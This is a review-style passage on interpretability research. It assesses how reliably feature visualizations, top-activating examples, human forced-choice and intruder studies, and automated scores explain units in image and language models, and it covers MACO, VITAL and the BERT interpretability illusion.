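| Activation of unit A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Activation of unit B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have their lowest activation at 0 and their highest at 1, so both can have the same pair of visualizations. (Tilting the flat stretches very slightly would give each unit a single lowest and highest point, and the argument would still hold.) But at 0.5, unit A has an activation of 0 and unit B has an activation of 1. Anyone who has seen only the extremes must make the same prediction for both. Predicting an activation of 0 is right for A but wrong by 1 for B. Predicting 0.5 minimizes the worst-case error, but is still wrong by 0.5 for both.

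The theorem generalizes this to any rule that predicts a unit's activations from its two extreme inputs and their activations. For every unit, there is another with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong, on at least one input, by at least half the range between the lowest and highest activation. Someone who always guesses the middle of the range is never wrong by more than half of it, so in the worst case the visualizations are no better than that guess. A second theorem shows that they don't even guarantee that someone can tell whether a new input's activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

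These results hold for neural networks in general, and also for much simpler functions. Units A and B both never fall as the input rises, so knowing that a unit has this property doesn't help tell them apart. Knowing that a unit is linear isn't enough either once there are two pixels. The earlier unit, with activation 1 + 3*p* − *q*, reaches its maximum of 4 at a white pixel followed by a black one, and its minimum of 0 at the reverse. A unit with activation 2 + 2*p* − 2*q* has the same maximum and minimum at the same images, but when both pixels are white, the first unit gives 3 and the second gives 2.

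It would help to know a limit on how steep a unit's response can be. If we knew that a unit's activation could never change more than 1.2 times as fast as its input, we could rule out both A and B, since each has a stretch where it rises twice as fast. A unit that went from 0 to 1 under that limit would have to lie between 0.4 and 0.6 at the midpoint. But the limit has to be small to be useful, and the thin streaks in the curve detectors' responses suggest that real units can be steep.

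The theorem is a worst-case result, so it rules out a guarantee that visualizations show what a unit responds to, but it gives no reason to think that they usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but researchers would need to know much more about what training produces to say how often networks learn them. The theorem is also compatible with people doing better than chance in forced-choice experiments. Their guesses may be right for the units in the experiment but would fail on others with the same extremes, and nobody can yet tell in advance which kind of unit they are looking at.

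If simplicity makes a visualization trustworthy, people should find simpler units easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues found tentative support for this among 84 units of InceptionV1. Units whose optimization paths turned less sharply in the first steps tended to be easier for people to interpret (a correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability). But how far the whole path strayed from a straight line was almost uncorrelated with interpretability (0.02).

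### Does the same reasoning apply to text?

Geirhos and colleagues argue that their reasoning extends to top-activating photographs, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave very differently near those points. Their work covers only images, so extending the reasoning to top-activating text is an inference.

The basic argument seems sound. Two language-model units could have the same ten strongest excerpts, all from rental contracts. At half strength, one might also fire on other legal text, and the other on anything with numbered paragraphs, including recipes. A researcher who reads only the ten excerpts would give both units the same description. In a real case, the description of the Arabic feature fits strong activations much better than weak ones.

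The proof would need rewriting for text, since it assumes inputs that vary smoothly between 0 and 1, as a pixel's brightness does, and a token is one item from a list. Text is probably no easier to handle than images. A limit on how steeply a unit's response can change is one of the few kinds of knowledge that can make a visualization reliable, and it is less clear what such a limit would mean for tokens, since none lies halfway between "lease" and "recipe".

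Top-activating text avoids the problem that the layer-by-layer check exposed, because it is real text and the model processes it as such. Top-activating photographs avoid it in the same way. The advantage comes from using natural inputs, so researchers who study images can get it by using photographs instead of synthesized images. In either modality, learning about moderate activations requires inputs that produce them.

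### Using the pictures as hypotheses

On their conference poster, Geirhos and colleagues still suggest using feature visualization to explore a network and generate hypotheses, but advise against using it to confirm them. For the dog-fur unit, for example, the first synthesized image suggested heads, and the more varied ones suggested fur. The researchers tested these hypotheses against photographs, and the photograph of the spoon supported fur. If the photographs had shown only heads, the researchers would have had to reconsider.

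If synthesized images only suggest what a unit responds to and photographs are used to test the suggestion, a poor visualization wastes time but doesn't by itself establish anything false. However, the visualization then no longer serves as ground truth. Somebody has to choose the photographs and judge what they show, which brings back the labeling work that synthesized images seemed to avoid.

Combining synthesized images with photographs doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation, because a developer who wants to deceive can tamper with both. Even if no one has tampered with the network, adding only the photographs that activate a unit most strongly leaves its weaker activations untested.

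### MACO

Another reply is to make better images. Fel and colleagues developed MACO for newer networks, for which the standard method produces images that people struggle to recognize. They found that the standard method's images for a vision transformer contained far more fine detail than photographs. MACO prevents this with a constraint taken from photographs.

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine. Each pattern has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a large collection of photographs and optimizes only the phases, so the picture keeps a natural balance of broad and fine patterns. Fel and colleagues chose to optimize phase because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognize objects mainly by it.

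They tested the pictures on 174 people and three networks. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph, with a square covering a different part of each, and chose the copy that activated a class unit more. Some participants were also shown standard visualizations, some were shown MACO's, and some were shown none. In a pilot study, people without any visualization were already right 83% of the time, so the team moved the squares to make the task harder.

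In the main study, the standard visualizations gave no significant advantage over no picture. MACO's did, and they also beat the standard ones. Without a mask that fades out unimportant regions, MACO's pictures multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 compared with no picture. That would raise a success rate of 60%, for example, to about 79%. This is good evidence that MACO's pictures help people with class units. The study didn't include units from the middle of a network, where researchers usually don't know the answer beforehand.

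Natural-looking pictures can also fail to show what a unit responds to. Fel and colleagues concede that realism doesn't make a picture a good explanation, and that showing some of a network's quirks might require images with a different balance of coarse and fine patterns from photographs. This is probably true of a unit that responds to an unnaturally fine texture. MACO holds the strength of fine patterns at the photographic average, so it may be unable to draw what the unit responds to most.

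### VITAL

Görgün and colleagues went further and replaced activation maximization with a method called VITAL, which synthesizes an image whose activations in earlier layers resemble those of a set of reference photographs. For a class unit, the references are 50 photographs of the class, and for an inner unit, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most.

The comparison ignores where in the image each activation occurs. Suppose that a channel has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 6 at four positions in the reference, in ascending order. A synthesized image that repeats the same pattern everywhere might give 5, 6, 6 and 7. VITAL subtracts the sorted lists entry by entry, squares the differences and averages them:

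(25 + 25 + 25 + 1) ÷ 4 = 19

An image with the pattern in only one place might give 0, 1, 2 and 6, for an error of just 0.25. This discourages the repetition found in many visualizations. For inner units, VITAL also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit, so that the image for a unit that detects ears leaves out the grass behind a dog.

In a study with 58 people, VITAL's synthesized images did better than MACO's on all three tasks. Participants rated how well the images matched a class name, rated how well they matched photographs that strongly activate an inner unit, and described the images in their own words. The second task favors VITAL, which builds its images from photographs of that kind. The description task is more convincing because participants had no class name or photograph to guide them, but it covered only class units.

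A second study, with 42 people, used the same kind of task as the MACO study:

| Method | Correct, class units | Correct, inner units |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.48% | 87.30% |
| MACO | 92.86% | 88.89% |
| VITAL | 100% | 95.24% |

The study covered only four class units and nine inner ones. The percentages for inner units would fit 110 correct answers out of 126 for the standard pictures, 112 for MACO's and 120 for VITAL's, so VITAL's lead over MACO may be only eight answers, and MACO's lead over the standard pictures only two. Without a group that saw no pictures, it's hard to know how much any method helped.

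VITAL's reliance on reference photographs is a bigger concern for anyone who wants ground truth, because changing the photographs can change what the synthesized images appear to show while barely affecting how the network classifies them. Görgün and colleagues tested this by adding photographs of other classes to the reference set, then using CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to identify the class in each synthesized image. CLIP was right 67% of the time with clean references and 47% of the time with 20 outside photographs added. The network under study still assigned more than 99% of the images to the intended class after the photographs were added.

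The same could happen with an inner unit. If a unit responds to rumpled cloth but the patches that activate it most strongly all show beds, VITAL will tend to draw a bed. The weighting may remove some irrelevant content, but the picture can't independently confirm what the photographs suggest, because it was made from them.

### Whether the newer methods pass the check

Geirhos and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a new visualization method to run their layer-by-layer check on it. Neither Fel and colleagues nor Görgün and colleagues report running it, so it is unknown whether MACO or VITAL passes.

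For MACO, the most relevant evidence is a measure of the distance between a picture and photographs of its class, based on activations in the network's intermediate layers. On a vision transformer, the average distance was 1,097 for MACO's pictures and 1,817 for the standard method's, and MACO also did better on the other two networks tested. But there is no baseline for photographs of other classes. MACO's cat is closer to photographed cats than the standard method's cat is, but a photograph of something else, such as a pizza, could be just as close or closer.

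VITAL is more likely to pass, because it directly copies the statistics of activations in intermediate layers. It could still fail, since it ignores position, which the check takes into account. A pass would also be weaker evidence than it would be for MACO. The check is informative when a method optimizes only for the final unit, yet its images activate the earlier layers as photographs do. VITAL optimizes for the earlier layers too, so a high score could simply mean that the optimization worked.

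## What experiments with human viewers measure

Researchers can test whether a picture helps people predict a unit's behavior, even if nobody can prove that the picture shows what the unit responds to. They show someone images that strongly activate the unit, then ask the person to predict how it responds to new images. They check the predictions against the unit's actual responses, so it doesn't matter how convincing the picture looks.

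### One trial

In a hypothetical trial for the dog-fur unit in InceptionV1, the right side of the screen shows the nine photographs that activate the unit most, all of shaggy dogs, and the left side shows the nine that activate it least, mostly of food. Two new photographs, a poodle and a bowl of soup, appear in the middle, and the participant has to choose the one that activates the unit more. They also rate their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learn the right answer. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

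Researchers call this a forced-choice task. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used it in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* to compare photographs with synthesized images as the examples at the sides. They took the two new photographs from opposite ends of the unit's activation range to find out how well people could do at best.

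In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as examples, 82% with synthesized images, and about half the time with no examples. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Ten people is a small sample, but in a second experiment, 23 people scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthesized images. With a single strongly activating example, they scored 73% with photographs and 64% with synthesized images. People who knew image networks well did no better than people who didn't. Scores were slightly higher for units hand-picked as easy to interpret than for random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

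Borowski and colleagues argue that the point of explaining a unit is to know how it behaves on natural images. This is their reply to the concern that photographs may have an unfair advantage as explanations when the new images are photographs too. Their reply seems right for claims about photographs, and it fits the finding that InceptionV1 processes synthesized images and photographs differently through most of its layers.

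### Covering part of a photograph

If the photographs that activate a unit most are all of dogs, the unit could be responding to the fur or the eyes. Synthesized images are supposed to show which. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether synthesized images do show this.

Participants judged which of two copies of a photograph activated a unit more strongly, the same kind of task as in the later MACO study. Each copy had a square covering a different part. One square was in the position that produced the unit's lowest activation, and the other was in the position that produced its highest. Someone who knew that the unit responds to eyes should pick the copy where the eyes are still visible.

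The study had 323 crowdworkers, with 50 taking the main test for each kind of example. The two lead authors also took it:

| Examples | Crowdworkers | Lead authors |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesized images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds mixed | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The synthesized images helped people slightly, but no more than photographs did. The paper's abstract gives a score of 68% for synthesized images. People who saw no examples still scored 60%, probably because covering the main object usually matters more than covering the background. A rule that always keeps the main object visible scored 63%, and so did a rule that prefers to cover the plainer part of the picture. So ten of the 17 points by which people with examples beat guessing required no knowledge of the unit.

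### Nine networks and harder pictures

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, again used whole photographs and extended the task to 767 units from nine image networks. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks. With photographs as examples, viewers answered about 80% correctly for every network. They did worse with synthesized images for every network. Bigger networks and networks trained on more data were no easier to understand, and viewers scored lower on some of the newest networks than on GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1).

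These scores come from the most extreme photographs. For two of the networks, the team repeated the task with new, less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. A photograph at that percentile ranks about 500th out of 50,000, so it still activates the unit strongly. Scores with photographs as examples dropped sharply, and scores with synthesized images fell almost to chance. The units that people understood best at the extremes were not reliably the ones they still understood in the harder version.

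An 80% score therefore supports a claim about a unit's strongest and weakest activations, but provides little evidence about the rest. The team considered whether the harder version was unfair, since less extreme photographs might activate a unit for a different reason. They found that activations tail off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, and concluded that these photographs reflect the same kind of behavior as the most extreme ones. But the activations of a unit that responds to both cats and cars could also tail off smoothly. In that case, the viewers' failure would correctly indicate that the top examples had left something out.

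### A program in place of the viewers

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000, so researchers have tried to replace the viewers. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) had a program choose whichever new photograph looked most like one of the strongly activating examples. The program matched people's choices only moderately well, and did best in a network's early layers.

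Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used a better measure of similarity, from a model trained to match human judgments of which images look alike. For each trial, the program calculates the probability of a correct choice as

*p* = σ( *α* × [ (*s*₁ − *s*₂) − (*w*₁ − *w*₂) ] )

Here *s*₁ is the average similarity between the strongly activating new photograph and the strongly activating examples, and *s*₂ is its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The *w*s are the same averages for the weakly activating new photograph. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and *α* is a constant the team tuned on 5% of the human data. Suppose the poodle has similarities of 0.6 and 0.4, the soup has 0.35 and 0.45, and *α* is 10. The bracket is then 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3, and *p* is σ(3), or about 0.95. The unit's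 score is the average of *p* over 20 trials.

Across the units in the nine-network study, this score correlated at 0.80 with the human scores. Only about 30 people saw each unit, so the human scores are noisy, and the team estimated that even a perfect substitute would reach only about 0.82. When the scores were averaged within each network, the correlation was 0.98. The team then picked the units that the program rated easiest and hardest in two networks, and 236 new participants found them easy and hard as predicted. They also scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units.

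The program only compares pictures, without using any description of what the unit detects. If it predicts people's scores about as well as the noise allows, a unit may score well mainly because its top photographs look alike and its bottom ones look different. People could notice that without being able to say what the unit responds to, or while having the wrong idea about it.

*AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) uses a different task, in which a program must find the odd one out in a set of inputs. This tests whether the inputs that most activate a unit resemble one another. The paper presents the approach as readily adaptable to text and biological data.

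### Succeeding by elimination

In the dog-fur trial, a participant can get the right answer without looking at the dogs. The examples on the left show food, and one of the new photographs shows soup, so the answer must be the other photograph.

Colin and colleagues tested how well people do without informative examples. They repeated the forced-choice task for two of the nine networks, but replaced each unit's most activating photographs with ones from the middle of its ranking, at position 25,000 out of 50,000. These photographs reveal little or nothing about what the unit responds to, so people should have scored 50% if the task measured only understanding of the unit. Scores were significantly above chance for both networks, at 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 participants, 1,840 trials).

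Evidence from Borowski and colleagues also suggests that the extra points came from the weakly activating examples. Their participants scored close to 50% when they saw no examples, and three said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.

The nine-network study had given ResNet-50 a higher score than ViT-B/32, 83% against 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order:

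| Network | Score | Score with uninformative examples | Points above baseline | Points above baseline ÷ points available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23.0 | 23.0 ÷ 40.0 = 0.58 |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26.4 | 26.4 ÷ 46.4 = 0.57 |

(The paper gives the second difference as 27 points.) The last column shows another reasonable correction, which accounts for a network with a higher baseline having less room to improve. On this measure the two networks are practically tied. The reversal is also small compared with its uncertainty, since the gap between 26.4 and 23.0 is 3.4 points and the confidence intervals of the two baselines alone make it uncertain by about 3 points either way. The control is therefore a good reason not to trust a three-point lead in raw scores, but only weak evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

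Elimination is only partly a flaw, because knowing what leaves a unit inactive is part of knowing what it responds to. But ruling out soup doesn't help anyone decide whether the unit responds to dogs, fur or animals in general. The automated score probably has the same weakness, since two of its four similarities compare the new photographs with the weakly activating examples.

### Clicking and describing

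Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that give viewers no wrong option to rule out. They used these tasks to study sparse-autoencoder features from the final stage of six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labeled photographs. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, trained for general use without such category labels.

To choose comparable features, the team picked 559 photographs covering a wide range of ImageNet's categories and, for each photograph, took the three features that mattered most to each network's answer. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, a MACO picture, and heat maps of where the feature fires. In the first task, they clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new photograph. The score depends on the clicked pixel's rank in that photograph's heat map, with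 the map's average value set to 0.5.

Suppose that the average value is higher than 60% of the pixels. A click at the 90th percentile then scores

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.875

and a click at the 30th percentile scores

0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) ÷ 0.6 = 0.25

The paper treats 0.5 as chance, but clicking at random would average 0.45 in this example, and less for a feature that fires in a very small area. The lower baseline makes high scores harder to reach, so it can't explain why people did well on such features. A more serious concern is that people may tend to click on the main object whatever the feature is. The instructions warned that the feature need not concern the main object, but the paper reports no version of the click task with uninformative examples, which would show how much this habit contributes to the scores.

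In the second task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Plausibility is the similarity, computed with CLIP, between a description and small crops of the nine strongly activating photographs. Descriptions paired with the wrong features have an average plausibility of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity, computed with a language model, between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

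Of the study's 377 participants, a companion abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, puts 228 in the click task, about 40 for each network. These are the median scores, except for confidence, which is an average:

| Network | Clicks (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
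| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of about the same size, on clicks, plausibility and agreement. People did best with networks whose features fire in small areas, which give a viewer something definite to point at. The correlation between how localized a network's features were and its click score was 0.91.

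Six networks are too few to support the paper's further conclusion that how well a network performs is unrelated to how interpretable it is. With six networks, a correlation must reach about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant. The correlation between plausibility and performance at dividing images into objects was −0.77, so the data can't distinguish between no relation and a fairly strong negative one.

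DINOv2 inspired the most confidence but came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. People thought they understood its features better than they did. When a study only asks people whether a unit is interpretable, their answers may therefore reflect a feeling of understanding rather than the ability to predict anything.

### Where the right answers come from

In the forced-choice task, the right answer is whichever photograph activates the unit more, which can be measured directly in the network. Colin and colleagues could not score responses this way. They counted a click as right if it matched a heat map, and a description as plausible if CLIP's output supported it.

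The heat maps come from RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. To check them, the team rescored the same clicks with heat maps from another method, HSIC. Every network's score fell, but ViT-B still scored highest and the rankings remained similar, with a correlation of 0.71, which is not statistically significant with six networks. But ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell from second place to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP. The finding that DINOv2 and SigLIP are hard to interpret therefore seems reliable, while the gap between ViT-B and the best foundation models depends heavily on the heat map method. RISE and HSIC also both work by covering parts of the image, so they could share errors.

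CLIP is an awkward choice for scoring the descriptions because it is also one of the six networks in the study. The team rescored the descriptions with six other image-text models. Their scores for individual descriptions correlated with CLIP's at roughly 0.7 to 0.9, and ViT-B stayed ahead of the four foundation models every time. Among those four, CLIP had the highest plausibility when scored with CLIP itself, but fell behind both DINO models when scored with the BLIP model.

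Even with several judges, none of them tests the description on the feature itself. They compare it with crops from the photographs that activate the feature most, so they can't tell when it is too broad. The paper concedes that an outside model can't provide direct ground truth on whether a description captures a feature. High agreement doesn't provide it either, because people who see the same nine photographs can make the same mistake.

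### What a correct prediction establishes

Someone who predicts activations well has evidence for a response claim, but not for a causal one.

The covered photographs in the 2021 study can show which part of an image causes a unit to activate. Participants predict how the unit's activation will change when, for example, a dog's eyes are covered. The study describes this task as a test of causal understanding, but nobody in these studies predicted how changing the unit would affect the network's output. Colin and colleagues selected features by their estimated contribution to the network's answers, which gives some reason to think those features matter, but that evidence comes from the network's gradients and not from the viewers.

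A high forced-choice score doesn't show that any particular interpretation is right. Participants never have to state one, so two people could answer every trial correctly while one thinks "dogs" and the other thinks "fur".

Oikarinen and colleagues tested interpretations by having people judge the content of images rather than predict a unit's activations. Crowdworkers saw an explanation such as "lizard" and marked which photographs fit it, without needing to know anything about the unit. The team then correlated these labels with the unit's activations across their full range. They did this for 100 neurons in each of two image networks, using explanations from five automatic methods.

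The best method averaged a correlation of 0.19, and the others averaged between 0.12 and 0.16. Errors by the crowdworkers probably lowered these figures. The team also attributes the low scores to the explanations, several of which described only the strongest activations. The best method was the only one of the five designed to explain the whole range of activations. These low correlations are compatible with forced-choice scores of 80%, because people can tell the photographs that activate a unit most from those that activate it least even when no short phrase describes how it responds to the rest.

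### Human tests of language-model units

The closest equivalent for text is an intruder test. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed a person five short excerpts, four of which activate a sparse-autoencoder feature, and asked which one doesn't, so nobody had to describe the feature in words. For example, four excerpts might contain legal phrases and the fifth a recipe.

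The two authors served as the human judges for 56 features of a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

Each trial took its four activating excerpts from a randomly chosen tenth of the feature's range of activation. The 65% score therefore covers both weak and strong activations, unlike the main forced-choice results for images. The score was 78% on the strongest activations alone.

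Guessing succeeds more often with two options than with five, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. If we assume that people either know the answer or guess, 80% on the forced-choice task means that they knew it in (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 60%, of trials. For the intruder task, 65% means (0.65 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or 56%, and the 78% on strong activations means about 73%. These results don't show that language is easier to interpret, because the vision study tested ordinary units, the language study tested sparse-autoencoder features, and authors judging their own test aren't typical participants.

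The intruder task could also have a version of the elimination problem. The other excerpts have highlights on the tokens that activate the feature, while the intruder has the same number of highlights on random tokens. Paulo and Belrose note that many features fire on several tokens in a row. Random highlights would tend to be scattered, so a person might spot the intruder from the pattern of highlights without understanding the text. Researchers could control for this by giving the intruder highlights with the same spacing as the others, or by showing five excerpts unrelated to the feature and checking whether people still pick the one with random highlights.

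In two other studies, people used written explanations to predict what activates a feature. In *SAEExplainer*, three annotators read an explanation and chose between a text that strongly activates the feature and a text with a similar meaning that doesn't activate it at all. With the best explanations, they averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50, or 87%. It is much harder to answer by elimination when the texts have similar meanings than when the options are unrelated. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators each made 450 predictions about 30 features, mainly to check a language model that does the same task. The model agreed with them 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between its scores and theirs was only 0.74. High agreement may be easy to reach if most of the texts clearly don't activate the feature.

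Paulo and Belrose also tested a language model as a substitute for people. Its intruder scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, similar to that of the automated score for images. When two people judged the same 40 features, with only three to five trials each, their scores had a correlation of 0.87. The model's correlations with these two people were 0.86 and 0.69, so how good the substitute looks depends on which person it is compared with.

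Most of the other human evidence for language consists of ratings. Bricken and colleagues had a person score features and neurons without knowing which were which, and the features scored far higher. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 comparison of two kinds of dictionary, five people rated 150 features of one model and seven people rated 192 of another, mostly without knowing where a feature came from. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) used five raters and found three kinds of dictionary about equally interpretable. For *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated features from 0 to 100. Random features averaged 52.8, and those involved in one of the model's tasks averaged 81.5.

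Hiding where a unit came from stops raters from favoring the method they prefer. But there is no right answer to check a rating against, so it can't reveal that a rater has misunderstood a feature. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors inspected 30 features per dictionary. The paper expects errors in both directions, with raters too sure of some interpretations and missing more abstract ones. The DINOv2 result shows how such ratings can go wrong. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and human raters gave similar scores to 100 features, but they may just share an impression.

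Vision has studies of this kind too. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, 16 students answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether a feature was interpretable. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) had 100 people rate explanations of 60 neurons. The user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* began with 21 people but covered only two neurons, one for bare branches and one for water, because even two took 25 minutes on average.

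The difference between the modalities is clearest in the tests that people can fail:

| Study | Modality | People | Units | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues, nine networks | Vision | Over 1,900 | 767 | Choose between two photographs |
| Colin and colleagues | Vision | 377 | About 5,900 | Click or describe |
| Paulo and Belrose | Language | 2 | 56 | Find the intruder |
| *SAEExplainer* | Language | 3 | 50 per person | Choose between two texts |
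| *C²R* | Language | 3 | 30 | Predict activations |

There is much less human evidence for language than for vision. Vision researchers have tested hundreds of people who had no part in the research, and have measured how well people score with no examples and with uninformative ones. The language tests rely on two or three people each. Scores in these tests are good, and the designs are stricter in some ways, with weaker activations in the intruder task and closely matched texts in *SAEExplainer*. But the small numbers of people and units limit how far the results generalize. In a pilot for their vision study, Colin and colleagues found that testing more units did more to stabilize a network's average score than testing each unit more often.

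Larger studies are possible with text, because crowdworkers can read two short excerpts as easily as they can look at two photographs, and the model supplies the right answer in the same way. The control with uninformative examples would also be easy to run with text, by replacing the four activating excerpts in an intruder trial with random ones and keeping the original highlight patterns.

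## Does readable text make explanations reliable?

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that readers can be badly misled by what ten sentences have in common, even though the sentences are easy to read and most people can quickly name a pattern. BERT is a language model that can turn a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and the team treated each number as the activation of one neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and read the sentences that activated a neuron most.

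The top sentences for neuron 221 suggest a different explanation in each of three sets of text. Among questions from Quora, they were questions about what particular songs mean. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and recounted events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Each list looks coherent, so a researcher who had seen only the Quora questions could reasonably have reported a neuron for song meanings.

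To see how common this was, the team gave raters sets of ten sentences without telling them whether a set was top-activating or random. Two raters judged each set:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both raters found a pattern | Raters disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top-activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

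Top-activating sentences have more in common than random ones. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is not evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit. The team counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections.

### Why the top sentences look alike

BERT gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so sentences on one subject form a cluster. The sentences with the highest activation in any direction tend to come from whichever cluster lies furthest that way. Suppose that each sentence had only two numbers, and that two collections contained three clusters each:

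| Cluster | Position | Activation of the first neuron | Activation of a random direction (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection A: songs | (5, 1) | 5 | 3.8 |
| Collection A: mathematics | (1, 5) | 1 | 4.6 |
| Collection A: recipes | (−3, −2) | −3 | −3.4 |
| Collection B: dated events | (4, −2) | 4 | 0.8 |
| Collection B: census figures | (0, 5) | 0 | 4 |
| Collection B: chemistry | (−4, 1) | −4 | −1.6 |

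The first neuron appears to respond to songs in collection A and to dated events in collection B. The random direction's top examples look just as tidy, with mathematics in one collection and census figures in the other. These patterns could appear even if the model used neither direction to represent a concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence for both parts of this account. A simple classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from using BERT's activations, so the collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. For neurons and directions with a pattern, the top sentences resembled one another in much the same way as each resembled its nearest neighbors. This was much less true for neurons and directions without a pattern.

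A few unusual sentences added to the illusion. The 1% of Quora questions that lay furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top activations, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons. However, the illusion remained when the team left out the most distant 10%. Raters also differed in how many patterns they saw, from about 0.6 per set for one person to 1.6 for another.

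Some neurons did track the same thing in all four collections. The team sorted each collection's sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from the lowest band to the highest. Only two of the 120 possible orderings of five bands are steady, so 1.7% of neuron-word pairs would pass by chance in a single collection. Between 23% and 30% did. Only 1.9% passed in all four collections, though that is still far more than would do so by chance. A pattern found in one collection is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but it needs testing on others.

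The main experiment covered only BERT's last layer and its summaries of whole sentences, though an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same problem.

### High scores, wrong explanations

Simulation scoring was meant to be stricter than reading, because an explanation has to predict activations on excerpts that the explainer hasn't seen. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked how much a high score guarantees. They took 300 of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, all with scores of at least 0.8. (They count about 1,700 such neurons, whereas OpenAI's summary gives just over 1,000.)

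They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else. To test the first half, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. To test the second half, they searched a large collection of text for strings that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them. They checked the results by hand, found over 95% of the sentences valid, and removed the faulty or ambiguous ones.

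On average, only 64% of the strings that fit an explanation activated the neuron, and the explanation covered 50% of the strings that activated it. The combined F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons. So the explanations were informative, but they were wrong too often to rely on. A neuron described as firing on "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. A neuron for color words responded to violet and pink but not magenta.

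Any activation above zero counted as firing, which is a demanding standard for explanations written from a neuron's strongest examples. But that standard can't explain why one neuron didn't fire on "Thursday".

The original scores missed these errors because each used only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation predicts is false. But if only one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random excerpts will all miss it about 99.5% of the time, and the explanation will get a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues later found the same weakness in mixtures of top-activating and random inputs.

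Among the 300 explanations, the correlation between simulation score and F1 score was −0.1. A strong correlation was unlikely because all 300 had high simulation scores, but a researcher still couldn't have used those scores to pick out the best explanations.

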